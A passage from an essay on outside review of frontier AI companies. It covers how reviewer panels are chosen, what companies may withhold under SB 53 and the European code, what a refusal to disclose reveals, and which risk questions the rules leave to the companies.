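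An aviation engineer may not understand the tests, and a reviewer who makes large errors isn't worth having just because those errors differ from the insiders' errors. Reviewers from the same community as the company can also criticize it, as METR's reviews of Anthropic show. A sensible panel would include both kinds of reviewer and publish their estimates separately, so that readers could see whether only the insiders agreed.

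### When a company says no

A company can also influence a review by choosing what the reviewers see. It often has a good reason to withhold material, since test details may help criminals and training methods are valuable. SB 53 allows companies to black out trade secrets and security information in what they publish, but requires them to describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The European chapter says that outside evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings. Campos and colleagues ask developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress such findings.

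Reviewers can learn something even from a refusal, if they are allowed to report it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 25% chance that an unseen test went badly, and that the company might refuse to show a bad result 80% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, for ordinary reasons of secrecy. A refusal then raises the chance of a bad result to 57%, while an agreement to show the result lowers it to about 8% before the reviewer sees it. A company that knows this has less to gain by refusing, so every review should list what the reviewers asked for and didn't get.

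Required reports can still become routine paperwork that repeats the same cautious sentences every quarter. A regulator could make that harder by asking for a few numerical forecasts that can be checked later, and by publishing last year's forecasts beside this year's results. Vague wording would then look like a failure to answer. Companies might respond by forecasting only what they were sure of, so the regulator should choose some of the questions.

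### What the rules leave alone

The present rules deal best with evidence that a company withholds and with employees who are afraid to report what they know. They have much less effect on who works at a lab. No regulator is likely to tell a company to hire people who doubt scaling, and it would be a bad idea to try, since a government could use the same power to make companies hire believers. An auditor could more reasonably ask whether the lab keeps and scores new employees' forecasts.

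The choice of questions is only a partial exception. The European chapter requires companies to assess four risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can't ignore these because its staff find them implausible. But no company has to ask whether scaling will stall, whether this year's alignment training will still work on next year's model, or whether a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Those questions come from the companies' own doctrines, and their largest decisions depend on the answers.
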